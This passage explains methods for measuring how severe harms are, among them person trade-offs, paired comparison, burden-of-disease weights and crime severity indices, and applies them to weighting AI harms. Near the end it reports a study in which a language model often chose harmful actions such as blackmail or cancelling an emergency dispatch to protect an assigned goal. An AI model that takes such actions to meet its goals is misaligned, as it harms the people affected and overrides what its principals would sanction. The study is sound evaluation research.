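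These results support Arnesen and Nord, because nobody made the participants reconcile their answers. By Murray's formulas, the median answer about saving lives gives paraplegia a weight of 0, while the median answer about preventing it gives 100/135 = 0.74. The exact gap is unreliable because a different small group answered each question. Even the same time trade-off about paraplegia implied a weight of about 0.23 in one group and 0.57 in the other. But the near unanimity about saving lives is hard to attribute to chance.

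The gap also creates a theoretical problem. In *The lack of theoretical support for using person trade-offs in QALY-type models*, Østerdal argues that health measures built on person trade-offs almost always violate the Pareto principle, which says that a change is an improvement if it benefits some people and harms nobody. Suppose an official uses the weight of 0 from the life-saving question. Fifty years with paraplegia then count as 50 healthy years, so replacing them with 40 healthy years counts as a loss of ten. But the median participant in the first group thought about 38 healthy years were as good as 50 with paraplegia, and so would have preferred the 40 healthy years.

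### Checking that the answers multiply

If person trade-offs measure ratios, they should multiply. Suppose someone thinks that treating one person in state A is as good as treating 10 in state B, and that treating one in B is as good as treating 10 in state C. They should then think that treating one in A is as good as treating 100 in C.

In *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*, Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004) gave this test to 44 master's students, who compared four chronic health states and a fatal one in all ten possible pairs. The researchers kept the 39 who were willing to trade and ranked the states consistently, and none of them met even a minimum standard for multiplying correctly. Comparing states of similar severity did not help, nor did leaving death out of the reference programme. Twenty-two students also answered a version with 100 people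 in the reference group instead of 10, and their answers were no more coherent.

Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003), in *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, found slightly more encouraging results. They asked members of the public to set priorities between patients of different ages, and very few people's answers multiplied exactly. But when they excluded people who did not keep the options in a consistent order, the results suggested that the answers would multiply on average. They recommend that every survey check for consistent ordering.

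When a rater's answers are inconsistent, the weight depends on which comparisons the researcher uses to calculate it. Suppose the same rater, asked directly, says that one person in A is equivalent to only 30 in C. State C is then 1/100 as bad as A by the indirect comparison but 1/30 as bad by the direct one, and the researcher has no basis in the data for choosing between them. Averaging over many people removes only the random part of such errors.

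### Wording, starting numbers and interviewers

In the largest of these studies of wording, Wittrup-Jensen and Pedersen interviewed 580 randomly chosen Danish adults at home in 2001. They divided them into four groups and varied the question in two ways. The programmes in the question either treated patients or prevented the same conditions. The question also asked either how many cures would equal saving 10 lives or how many deaths people would accept in exchange for 1,000 cures.

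Asking about deaths accepted instead of lives saved made no clear difference. This is surprising, because psychologists have often found that losses affect people more than equal gains. Asking about prevention instead of treatment, however, produced significantly different values for most of the health states. An evaluator therefore can't simply pool answers about curing people with answers about protecting them.

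Respondents in the Danish study also contradicted themselves within a single interview. In warm-up exercises, they ranked the worst health state on the list, with extreme problems in every area, below immediate death, scoring it at about 5 out of 100 compared with 16 for death. But their person trade-offs gave the same state an average value of about 0.6, which means a disability weight of 0.4. At that weight, curing 25 people of the state is as good as saving 10 lives. The researchers attribute the high values partly to the study's design, in which interviewers moved people through a fixed series of numbers.

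The interviewer's way of searching for the answer can affect the result in other studies too. Earlier researchers had got different answers depending on whether the suggested numbers went up or down, so Damschroder and colleagues (2005) let people name their own number. When somebody could not think of one, the interviewer started with 6 billion, roughly the world's population, and alternated between high and low numbers. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* adds that results can depend on the order of the scenarios and on whether people may say they have no preference.

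A computer seems to work as well as a human interviewer for person trade-off questions. *The validity of person tradeoff measurements* (Damschroder, Baron and colleagues, 2004) randomly assigned 95 people to a computer or an interviewer and asked them to compare foot numbness, leg paralysis and quadriplegia. The relative values did not differ between the two groups. This makes large online surveys feasible, although it doesn't show that either method yields coherent answers.

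### People who will not trade

Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2004) observe in *Refusals to Make Trade-Offs* that many people refuse to make these trade-offs. Few refuse openly. The researchers interviewed 75 people in the Midwest and excluded two for protesting against the questions. One of the two called the person trade-offs "disgusting" and compared them to choosing which child to love more.

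People more often refuse to make the trade-off by giving what looks like an ordinary answer. Some say that curing 100 people of a mild condition is as good as curing 100 of a severe one, which implies that the conditions are equally bad. Others say that no number of mild cases could equal the severe ones, which implies that the mild condition has no severity. When participants compared leg pain with shortness of breath, at least a quarter said that no number of people with leg pain would be enough. One man said he would still help those who were short of breath even if six billion people had leg pain.

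A rater may have good reasons for either answer. Someone who gives the first may believe that every patient deserves an equal chance of treatment, and someone who gives the second may believe that many small burdens never add up to a great one. A rater may also give either answer just to get out of an unpleasant task. Tetlock (2000) describes the view that people find trade-offs too complex, stressful and socially awkward to manage well, even though they make them whenever they shop or vote. Researchers can't tell from the number alone which explanation is right.

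In two randomised internet trials with 2,400 people, people refused more often when the question no longer cast them as decision makers, and less often as the pressure to decide increased. Putting the rater in charge of a budget is therefore sensible. Pressing harder is riskier, because people under pressure may give numbers they do not believe, as seen in Geneva.

Wittrup-Jensen and Pedersen avoided infinite answers for the five mildest health states by comparing them with multiple sclerosis instead of death. People can more easily imagine how many headaches would equal a chronic disease than how many would equal a death. But to place the mild states on a scale that ends at death, a researcher has to multiply one ratio by another, and all 39 of Schwarzinger's students failed at that step.

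### How many privacy breaches equal one injury?

To compare AI harms, an evaluator could describe a developer who can fix only one of two faults before releasing a chatbot. One fault will expose some users' medical records to strangers, and the other will make the chatbot give one user bad advice that leads to a week in hospital. The evaluator would then ask how many users the first fault would have to expose for the two repairs to be equally worthwhile.

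If the typical answer is 200, exposing one person's records is 1/200 as bad as the injury. A further question can connect both harms to death. If raters judge that preventing 50 such injuries is as good as preventing one death, an injury scores 0.02 on a scale where death is 1, and exposing one person's records scores 0.0001. One death is then as bad as exposing 10,000 people's records. This rate comes from raters' answers, unlike the rates implied by the Delphi study's severity table.

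An exchange rate of this kind would let evaluators compare models that fail in different ways. Suppose that over a year one model exposes the data of 3,000 users and injures one person, while another injures ten and exposes nobody's data. If harms can be added, then at a rate of 200 breaches per injury the first model is worse, with the equivalent of 16 injuries to the second model's 10. At 1,000 breaches per injury, the first model is better, with the equivalent of 4 injuries to 10. The two are equal at about 333. To rank these models, an evaluator needs only good evidence that most raters would put the rate well above or well below 333.

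The question should be about preventing harm, since that is what a refusal or a filter does, and its wording should stay the same throughout the survey. Asking about prevention also avoids most of the trouble in Geneva, because all the users start out unharmed and respondents don't have to say whether a disabled person's life is worth less than a healthy person's. That problem could return if the descriptions said who the users were, for example a bedridden patient and a healthy student.

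Some raters should also compare breaches with deaths directly. If their median answer is 2,000 breaches per death, a breach scores 0.0005, five times the score implied by the chain through injuries. Past tests of this kind suggest that such gaps will be common. The evaluator should publish both figures and check whether they rank any models differently, but should not ask raters to make their answers consistent.

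Refusals are likely too, and some will reflect considered views. A rater may believe that privacy is a right a company should not trade against anything, that no number of leaked records could justify leaving someone to be injured, or that every user deserves equal protection. The survey should offer "no number would be enough" and "I would not choose on this basis" as separate answers, and ask raters who choose either one why, so that a moral objection is not recorded as an estimate of severity.

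How the evaluator treats refusals can change the result considerably. Suppose one rater says that an injury is as bad as 10 breaches, a second says 100, and a third says that no number of breaches would be as bad. The median answer is 100, so a breach is 0.01 as bad as the injury. If the evaluator instead converts each answer to a severity, the three severities are 0.1, 0.01 and 0. Their average is 0.037, which makes one injury as bad as about 27 breaches. The evaluator should choose between these methods before seeing the answers, and report the share of raters who refused beside the result.

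## Asking which is worse: paired comparison

In a paired comparison, a rater reads two case descriptions and says only which is worse. The rater doesn't have to come up with a number or decide how many privacy breaches equal an injury. Researchers then infer how far apart the cases are in severity from how often raters disagree.

### From choices to distances

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model for doing this in 1927. He assumed that impressions of a case's severity vary, forming a bell curve around an average, which is the case's score. In his model, a rater chooses whichever case seems more severe at the time. Raters often disagree when two scores are close, because the curves overlap, but almost all of them choose the same case when the scores are far apart.

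In the simplest version of the model, every curve has the same width. The unit of the scale is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions, which gives:

- share of raters who judge A worse than B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. Working backwards turns a share into a distance:

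| Share who judge A worse than B | Distance from B up to A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 69% | 0.5 |
| 84% | 1 |
| 97.7% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 3 |

A researcher can check the model's predictions. If 84 per cent of raters judge A worse than B, and 84 per cent judge B worse than C, then A lies two units above C, and about 98 per cent should judge A worse than C.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952, and AI researchers now use it widely. It replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

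- share who judge A worse than B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))
- score of A − score of B = ln(share / (1 − share))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share of 84 per cent gives a distance of ln(0.84 / 0.16) = 1.66. The units are smaller than Thurstone's, but the two models' results rarely differ by much. In the example with three cases, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 96.5 per cent of raters will judge A worse than C.

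Raising e to the power 1.66 gives 5.25, which means that raters are 5.25 times as likely to choose A as to choose B. Both models give interval scales at best, so this doesn't mean that A is 5.25 times as bad as B.

### Leaving out most of the pairs

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of cases. A set of n cases makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 cases make 45 pairs and the 141 offences in Sellin and Wolfgang's first list make 9,870. Sellin and Wolfgang wanted ratio numbers, which paired comparison doesn't provide, but the number of pairs would have been a serious obstacle anyway. Thurstone's original calculation requires a percentage for every pair. With 50 answers per pair and 15 pairs per person, the full list would have needed 32,900 raters.

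Researchers now avoid this by fitting all the scores at once. Chess ratings work similarly, since two players who have never met can be compared through opponents they have both faced. A case needs only enough comparisons to connect it firmly to the others.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* uses three sets of political texts, in which human raters compared only 1 to 11 per cent of the possible pairs. In one set of 935 campaign advertisements, each text appeared in about 20 pairs. At that rate, Sellin and Wolfgang's 141 offences would need 1,410 pairs, and 94 people could judge each pair once by answering 15 questions each.

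### Thirty thousand people on who is healthier

For the 2010 Global Burden of Disease study, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, used paired comparison to replace weights that came mostly from health professionals. They surveyed 30,230 members of the public between October 2009 and May 2011:

| Survey | Method | People | With higher education |
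|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh (one rural subdistrict) | Home interviews | 2,610 | 4% |
| Indonesia (three provinces) | Home interviews | 2,430 | 35% |
| Peru (Lima) | Home interviews | 2,926 | 41% |
| Tanzania (Pemba Island) | Home interviews | 2,613 | 1% |
| United States | Telephone | 3,323 | 62% |
| Web (167 countries) | Open to any adult | 16,328 | 93% |

For the first five surveys, the researchers selected households or telephone numbers at random. About 93 per cent of the people selected for home interviews took part, as did 69 per cent of those selected for the telephone survey. The web respondents were volunteers recruited through scientific journals, conferences and social media, and 44 per cent of them lived in the United States.

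Each person in the household and telephone surveys judged who was healthier in 15 pairs, which a computer drew at random from 108 health states. The researchers chose states they could describe in 35 words or fewer and that could plausibly last a lifetime, so that respondents would not confuse a severe illness with a long one. The web survey had four versions, which together covered all 220 states in the study, including short-lived ones such as a broken bone.

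The researchers analysed the answers with probit regression, which fits Thurstone's model to all the choices together. They coded each answer as 1 for the state the respondent called healthier, −1 for the other state in the pair and 0 for all other states. The regression then found the 220 scores that best explain the choices. The pooled surveys supplied 379,492 answers, an average of about 16 for each of the 24,090 possible pairs.

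Paired comparison has a major practical advantage over the person trade-off because it asks a simpler question. In Bangladesh, 43 per cent of respondents had no formal education, and they would probably have struggled with the Geneva panel's questions about extending the lives of N people. Paired comparison produced similar scales in most of the surveys, although the answers from Bangladesh were the noisiest.

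### Placing death on the scale

The probit scores showed which states were worse and how far apart they were, but not how any of them compared with death, which a DALY calculation also requires.

One version of the web survey therefore included population health equivalence questions about 30 of the states. Respondents compared a programme that saves lives with one that prevents an illness and said which produced the greater health benefit overall. If someone says that preventing an illness in 5,000 people produces more health than saving 1,000 lives, then for that person the illness must have a disability weight above 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. Each answer gives only an upper or lower limit on the weight, so the researchers used a regression designed for such data to combine the answers.

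They now had two results for each of the 30 states, a probit score and a weight w between 0 and 1. They fitted a straight line between them:

- probit score = a + b × ln(w / (1 − w))

The logarithm stretches the range from 0 to 1 into a scale without limits, so no converted weight can fall below 0 or above 1. Salomon and colleagues used this line to convert the scores of all 220 states. Finally, they allowed for differences between the surveys by simulating many values for each state and averaging the resulting weights.

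The line cannot change the order of the states, but it can change the weights a great deal. Suppose the equivalence answers had placed every state one unit lower or higher on the logarithmic scale. Ignoring the final averaging step, three of the published weights would change as follows:

| Condition | One unit lower | Published weight | One unit higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV with treatment | 0.020 | 0.053 | 0.132 |
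| Blindness | 0.082 | 0.195 | 0.397 |
| Severe multiple sclerosis | 0.470 | 0.707 | 0.868 |

All three columns fit the 379,492 paired comparisons equally well. In the earlier example of a district where two people drown and ten go blind, the drownings account for 80 DALYs and the blindness for 16, 39 or 79, depending on the column. The equivalence questions therefore determine whether the district should regard blindness as a minor problem or as one roughly equal to drowning.

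The evidence for the line is much weaker than for the order. The equivalence questions went only to web respondents, who were volunteers and nearly all highly educated. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people in different countries would make similar trade-offs between illness and death.

For the 2013 revision, Salomon and colleagues tried the equivalence questions again on a more representative sample in four European countries. Too many respondents seemed to answer at random, and their answers did not vary as they should have with the size of the programmes or the severity of the illnesses. So the researchers kept the new paired comparisons but reused the 2010 equivalence answers. More than 60,000 people had by then helped rank the conditions, but a small group of volunteers still determined how bad each was compared with death.

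The anchor does not explain every surprising weight. The World Health Organization's previous list gave infertility a higher weight (0.18) than acute low back pain (0.06). The 2010 weights reversed that order, with infertility at about 0.01 and acute low back pain at about 0.27. Since the line preserves the order of the probit scores, the reversal must come from differences in the raters, the question or the descriptions.

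### What disagreement can show

Inferring distances from disagreement assumes that people disagree more about which of two cases is worse when the cases are closer in severity. This assumption is often reasonable, but it has two kinds of exception.

Paired comparison can exaggerate a tiny difference when nearly all raters agree about it. Nearly all raters would say that losing $101 is worse than losing $100, so the model would place the two losses far apart. The same problem arises whenever one description contains everything in the other plus one small extra harm, so it is best not to pair such descriptions directly.

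In other cases, people disagree because they have different values. Suppose half of raters think a leaked medical record is much worse than a racist insult, and the other half think the insult is much worse. The model gives both the same score, although no rater thinks they are equally bad. An evaluator should check whether different groups of raters consistently give different answers before treating an even split as a tie.

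Careless answers also shrink the distances, and they shrink the large ones most. Suppose a fifth of answers are random. A pair that would have split 97.7 to 2.3 now splits about 88 to 12, which reduces the distance from 2 units to 1.2. For a pair that would have split 84 to 16, the distance falls only from 1 unit to about 0.75. In the combined burden of disease surveys, 7,810 people saw the same pair as their first and last question, and 71 per cent gave the same answer both times. Random answering would produce 50 per cent. Some of the people who changed their answer must have found the two states hard to separate, which the model allows for, but others probably made a mistake.

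### Paired comparison of crimes

Thurstone tested his model on crimes in 1927, asking 266 students to compare 19 offences that ranged from vagrancy to murder. The scores reproduced the students' choices with little error. Rape ranked as the most serious offence, ahead of murder. When Clyde Coombs repeated the study with American students in 1966, murder ranked first.

Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, applied the method in New Zealand. Seventy-eight university students and army personnel judged all 45 pairs of ten crimes, and Trynes discarded the answers of one person who had been inconsistent. The other 77 produced this scale, on which the least serious crime has a score of zero by convention:

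| Crime | Score | Share who judged it worse than the crime in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Possession and use of cannabis | 0 | |
| Receiving stolen property | 0.23 | 79% |
| Theft | 0.92 | 90% |
| Burglary | 1.63 | 94% |
| Arson | 2.48 | 90% |
| Aggravated assault | 2.65 | 66% |
| Kidnapping | 3.04 | 52% |
| Manslaughter | 3.66 | 78% |
| Rape | 4.05 | 52% |
| Murder | 5.38 | 91% |

Raters found the task easy. Trynes measured their consistency by counting circular triads, in which someone judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but C worse than A. About 95 per cent of raters were at least 96 per cent consistent, though the instructions had explained what consistency meant and asked for it. The crimes also ranked in a similar order in an earlier New Zealand study that used magnitude estimation.

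The distances are much less reliable than the order. In 16 of the 45 pairs, every rater chose the same crime. A share of 100 per cent corresponds to an infinite distance, so Trynes had to leave those pairs out of the calculation. All 77 raters judged murder worse than every other crime except rape, so murder's position depends entirely on the seven who judged rape worse. If only three had done so, murder would have been 1.76 units above rape instead of 1.34.

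Near-unanimous pairs give unreliable distances even when the researcher can use them, because a few votes can change the result a lot. Moving from 50 to 51 per cent agreement adds 0.025 units to a distance, but moving from 98 to 99 per cent adds 0.27. In the New Zealand data, three people judged cannabis worse than burglary, and one judged receiving stolen property worse than burglary. On its own, that difference of two people would place receiving stolen property 0.46 units below cannabis. In the direct comparison, 79 per cent of raters put receiving stolen property above cannabis, which implies a gap of 0.81 units in the other direction. The table shows a gap of only 0.23 because it averages such conflicting results.

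A larger sample does not necessarily solve the problem, because it will contain more mistakes. In Coombs's study, about 2 per cent of students judged receiving stolen goods worse than murder. If those answers were slips, as a later researcher argued, this comparison's contribution to the distance between the two crimes depends on how often students circled the wrong word.

Researchers can reduce the problem by adding intermediate cases. If raters split 75 to 25 on a pair, researchers can estimate the distance between the two cases, and several such steps can connect a minor theft to a murder. For very large gaps, a person trade-off may be more informative, though it has its own difficulties.

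The unit of the scale also depends on how much the raters agree. Students and army personnel put the ten crimes in the same order, but the students' scale was 6.36 units long and the army's 5.72. Trynes took this to mean that the students agreed more among themselves. The longer scale does not show that they saw a wider moral gap between cannabis and murder. An evaluator comparing two groups' scales should therefore not assume that one unit is the same amount of severity in both.

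### Language models as judges of pairs

AI researchers often have a language model choose between two outputs. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HarmProfile*, used this approach to compare the harmfulness of more than 80,000 texts from 23 models. For each model and category of harm, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared ten texts with those of three other models and chose the more harmful text in each pair. The researchers randomised the order of presentation, since language models may favour the first or second option. They then calculated the model's win rate and averaged it with a direct harmfulness score between 0 and 1 from an automated grader:

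- harmfulness = 0.5 × direct score + 0.5 × win rate

A text's win rate depends on which texts it is compared with, so it is not a severity score. A moderately harmful text will win most comparisons with mild texts and lose most with severe ones. If every model's texts became less harmful without changing their order, all the win rates would stay the same. A Bradley-Terry model would at least correct for the severity of the texts each one is compared with.

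The correlation between the win rate and the direct score was only 0.41, so the choice of method affects which models look most harmful. Averaging the two lets a high value on one make up for a low value on the other, although Ma and colleagues argue that combining them means a model must rank highly on both to count as robustly harmful. A model with a direct score of 0.5 and a win rate of 0.9 averages 0.7, the same as a model with 0.7 on both. Publishing the two numbers separately would avoid this.

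The judge also compared texts only within each category of harm. The scores of one model, GLM-5.1, were 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising content, but they do not show which would do more damage.

Comparing pairs may not be the best use of a language model, though it can work better than asking for a plain rating. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* had five models rate political texts from 1 to 9 and also compare them in pairs. The plain ratings did worse because the models used only a few of the available numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

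The researchers largely solved this by using the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer. If a model gives a 30 per cent probability to 6, 60 per cent to 7 and 10 per cent to 8, the text scores 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.8, and small differences between texts become visible. These are the results for the largest Qwen model, which saw five examples first:

| Texts | Correlation with human order: pairs | Correlation with human order: direct | Typical error: pairs | Typical error: direct |
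|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negativity of campaign advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding in Congress | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Weighted direct ratings matched the human order better than paired comparisons did on all three sets. They also required fewer judgments, since each text needs only one rating. Paired comparisons came closer to the human distances between texts on two of the three sets, which matters if severity scores will be averaged. This test may slightly favour pairs, because the human scores also came from a Bradley-Terry model. None of the texts concerned the severity of harm, so the results may differ for harmful outputs.

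Direct rating also requires access to the probabilities, which companies often restrict. When the researchers tried GPT-4o, at least one of the nine answers was usually missing from the list of probabilities that OpenAI provides. Paired comparison requires only a choice, so an evaluator can use it with any model.

### A scale of the model's own choices

In the studies above, language models stood in for human raters. Researchers can also use paired comparison to study how a model itself ranks harms. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They wrote descriptions of 18 harmful actions, from sending a private meeting schedule to an outsider to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. They added four reference outcomes:

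- making a person wait ten more minutes for a non-urgent online service
- causing a person to lose a month's income
- causing a person to suffer a life-threatening injury
- causing 100 people to die

The model compared these 22 items in pairs, choosing which would be more severe if carried out. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options, averaged the probabilities the model gave each answer, and fitted a Bradley-Terry scale. The scale's order matched the model's choice in 98 per cent of pairs.

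The reference outcomes make the scale easier to interpret by showing, for instance, whether the model places blackmail above or below the loss of a month's income. They do not make it a ratio scale, because the distance between one injury and 100 deaths still reflects only how firmly the model chooses between them.

Jaipersaud and Creager then tested whether the scale predicted what the model would do. They paired each of 14 goals, such as finishing a report on time or preventing a hospital from closing, with each of the 18 harmful actions, making 252 dilemmas. In each one, they told the model that it could protect the goal only by carrying out the harmful action. The severity scores alone explained 30 per cent of the variation in the model's preferences on dilemmas left out of the fitting. Adding a similar scale for the importance of the goals raised this to 56 per cent.

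The model's behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. The researchers put 94 of the dilemmas into fictional scenarios. The model chose the harmful action 48 per cent of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 74 per cent of the time when it had to act through a software tool. In a simulated mailbox where it had to find the relevant facts itself, it chose the harmful action 3 per cent of the time, mainly because it usually failed to resolve the dilemma at all. The harms were equally severe in each setting, so a severity scale alone cannot predict how often a model will cause them.

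A scale built from people's judgments records how bad people think harms are, so it can supply weights for harmful outputs. A scale built from a model's choices describes that model's priorities. If Qwen rated blackmail as trivial, that would be a reason to worry about Qwen, not to give blackmail a low weight. The units also differ, because distances on a human scale come mostly from disagreement between people, while distances on the model's scale come from its probabilities. A more confident model would therefore produce a longer scale without judging the harms to be any further apart.

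Comparing the two kinds of scale could still be useful, and it would not cost much. The 22 items make 231 pairs, and 308 people answering 15 questions each could provide 20 judgments of every pair. A developer could then look for harms that the model ranks much lower than people do and test the model's behaviour on those first.

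## Taking weights from sentences and costs instead of surveys

Most governments and police forces that weight crimes by severity have based the weights on punishments rather than on survey methods such as magnitude estimation, person trade-offs and paired comparisons. They assume that courts punish worse crimes more heavily. Canada introduced a national index of this kind in 2009, and England and Wales have had two since 2016. In *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?*, the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing lists others for Denmark, Sweden, Western Australia, California and New Zealand.

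### Why officials passed over opinion surveys

In 2004, Canada's police chiefs asked the national statistics agency for a measure that petty offences would not dominate. Thefts under $5,000 and mischief made up about 40 per cent of recorded crime. Statistics Canada's *The Crime Severity Index* explains that the weights had to be objective, easy to understand, easy to update and available from existing data. The designers considered public opinion, financial costs and maximum penalties, but only court records, which the agency already collected, met every condition.

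The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2016) came to a similar view for England and Wales, rejecting survey ratings and cost estimates because the methods were too complex for users to follow or the data were not detailed enough.

In *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud add a political reason for using sentencing guidelines. Officers in Britain, Australia and Latin America had told them that police could not openly use a harm index without government approval. Ministers can more easily approve an index based on sentencing guidelines than one based on an academic survey, because Parliament set up the body that writes the guidelines. The guidelines also cost nothing to use.

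American prosecutors have used survey weights in their daily work, contrary to Sherman and colleagues' claim that no agency ever did. Roth (1978), in *Prosecutor Perceptions of Crime Seriousness*, describes a computer system that scored each case with Sellin and Wolfgang's original index to help busy offices decide which cases to prepare first. At least 91 jurisdictions had installed it or were doing so. But its users doubted that ratings published in 1964 still held, or that they applied outside the original sample, and the index had no scores for drug offences or vice. Roth had to survey 909 prosecutors to produce new scores, whereas courts pass new sentences for most offences every year.

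### Three ways to turn a sentence into a weight

Canada multiplies the share of convicted people who go to prison by their average sentence in days. *Crime Severity Index* (2023), a guide to the measure, gives robbery as an example:

- weight for robbery = 72.9% × 640 days = 466

Disturbing the peace has a weight of 12. Police recorded almost five times as many disturbances as robberies, but the robberies contributed eight times as much to the index.

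Fines and community sentences count for nothing in Canada, so an offence that never leads to prison would have a weight of zero. ONS avoids this by converting them into days of prison. Its weight for shoplifting comes from 358,955 people whom courts sentenced between 2011 and 2015:

| Sentence | Share of offenders | Equivalent days in prison | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 0.19 | 56 | 10.6 |
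| Community order | 0.24 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Fine | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to 12.7, which rounds to 13. The average fine was £85, which ONS divided by a typical day's income of £88. ONS counted the community order as 60 hours of unpaid work, at 7.5 hours a day. A day's pay, a day's unpaid work and a day in prison therefore count equally, although few offenders would consider them equally severe. The other 39 per cent of shoplifters received suspended sentences, discharges or other outcomes that add nothing to the weight.

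The Cambridge index uses the starting point in the sentencing guidelines, which is the sentence for a first offender when nothing makes the crime better or worse than usual. For murder this is 15 years:

- weight for murder = 15 × 365 days = 5,475

For fines, the index counts the days of minimum-wage work needed to pay them, which originally gave 1, 2 or 3 points. After wages rose, the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing calculated that fines based on current earnings would score 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4. It kept the old scores, partly so that police forces would not have to change their databases. The new scores would have nearly halved the ratio of a murder's score to a minor theft's.

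### How far the two English measures disagree

Ashby (2017), in *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity*, applied both English measures to the crimes that police recorded in the year to March 2016. He matched the weights for 120 categories of offence, including these:

| Offence | Cambridge weight | ONS weight | ONS divided by Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and manslaughter | 5,475 | 7,979 | 1.5 |
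| Rape of a woman | 1,825 | 2,895 | 1.6 |
| Robbery of a person | 365 | 746 | 2.0 |
| Shoplifting | 2 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Assault with injury | 19 | 184 | 9.7 |
| Burglary of a home | 19 | 438 | 23 |
| Possession of false documents | 3 | 199 | 66 |

The last column varies, so the two measures differ in more than their units. One rape counts as much as 96 burglaries on the Cambridge index but fewer than 7 on the ONS score. Higgins (2017), in *Mixed signals for police improvement*, finds it hard to accept that robbery is 18 times as serious as burglary, as the guidelines imply, when the ratio based on actual sentences is only 1.7.

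These differences affect the totals. Rape accounts for 36.3 per cent of all harm on the Cambridge index and 20.1 per cent on the ONS score, while burglary of homes accounts for 2.1 and 16.1 per cent respectively. The West Midlands police area has the third-highest rate of harm on one measure and the seventeenth-highest on the other. Ashby also found that if the government distributed a quarter of its police grant according to harm, switching measures would change the annual funding of 33 of the 43 forces by more than £1 million each.

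Actual sentences are usually longer than the starting points, probably because many convicted offenders have a record or committed an unusually serious version of the crime. In one year, police issued penalty notices for more than 12,000 shoplifting cases, so those minor thefts never entered the sentencing figures.

Missing data explain at least one of the gaps. The intentional destruction of a viable unborn child scores 365 on the Cambridge index and 15 on the ONS score. ONS's published list of substitutes shows that it had no sentencing data for this offence and used the weight for infanticide. Ashby suggests instead that courts may be lenient because of the offender's state of mind.

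Ashby concludes that both measures are better than a plain count and that neither is clearly better than the other. Both come from the same country's courts and express severity in days of prison, yet they can differ more than tenfold on the relative severity of two common crimes. An evaluator therefore has reason to doubt that such weights are precise.

### Sentences still measure blame

Sherman and colleagues wanted to measure harm alone. A murder does the same damage whether the killer is a first offender or has killed before, so they chose starting points to keep criminal history out of the weights. But the guidelines also take account of how much an offender is to blame for the crime itself, as the weights for causing a death show:

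| Offence | Cambridge weight | ONS weight |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and manslaughter | 5,475 | 7,979 |
| Causing death by dangerous driving | 1,095 | 1,092 |
| Causing death by careless driving | 3 | 112 |

The Cambridge index gives killing someone by careless driving barely more weight than shoplifting. How much the offender was to blame made much less difference in the 1977 American survey, where reckless driving that killed someone scored over half as much as a fatal stabbing. Death by dangerous driving, the closest English equivalent, has a fifth of the weight of murder on the Cambridge index and a seventh on the ONS score.

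Sentences do have an advantage over surveys at the top of the scale, where they put killings much further above petty thefts. A fatal stabbing scored only 21 times as much as a $10 theft in the 1977 survey. Moreau's *Understanding and using the police-reported Crime Severity Index* reports that murder counts for about 280 times as much as a property theft in Canada. The ratio of murder to shoplifting is about 610 on the ONS score and 2,700 on the Cambridge index. The thefts are not identical, but the gaps between the ratios are too large for that to be the main reason.

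The ratios for murder still depend on convention, since nobody knows in advance how many days a life sentence will last. Canada counts it as 25 years, the ONS uses 30 years for murder, and the Cambridge index uses the 15-year minimum term. A sentence also cannot exceed a lifetime, so the worst crimes all score about the same unless the index counts each victim separately.

Changes in the law can change the weights even when the harm stays the same. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* announces a higher maximum penalty for selling dangerous weapons to under-18s. If courts respond with longer sentences, the offence's weight will rise even though each sale does no more harm than before. Babyak, Alavi and colleagues (2009), in *The Methodology of the Police-Reported Crime Severity Index*, tested how Canada's index responds to such changes by doubling the weights for robbery,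 homicide, assault and weapons offences. The index still mostly followed the number of crimes. That is reassuring for anyone tracking a total over time, but it doesn't show how the severity of a robbery compares with that of a fraud.

Weights based on court records still required judgment. Canadian police wanted thefts of cheap and expensive cars to have the same weight. Babyak and colleagues found that courts punished thefts of expensive cars more heavily, but settled on a single combined weight as a compromise.

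### Putting a price on harm

Money is another possible unit. In the 1980s, American researchers estimated the cost of a crime to its victims by combining several kinds of record:

- cost = direct losses + (chance of injury × typical jury award for that injury) + (chance of death × value of a life)

Direct losses include medical bills and lost wages. The jury awards came from accident cases and covered pain, suffering and fear. Because the cases were accidents, criminal intent doesn't affect the figure, which is an advantage over using criminal sentences.

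Suppose a type of robbery costs the victim $500 on average, leads to an injury valued at $20,000 in one case in ten, and kills one victim in a thousand. If a life is valued at $10 million, the average cost per robbery is 500 + 2,000 + 10,000 = $12,500. Deaths account for four fifths of that total, so changing the value placed on a life would change the weight far more than better data on stolen property would.

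Researchers can also ask how much people would pay to prevent a crime. If 100,000 households would each pay $50 for a programme that prevents 500 burglaries, each burglary prevented is worth $10,000. This value can include the fear felt by people who have never been burgled. But richer households can afford to pay more, so the same burglary would be rated as worse in a rich city than in a poor one.

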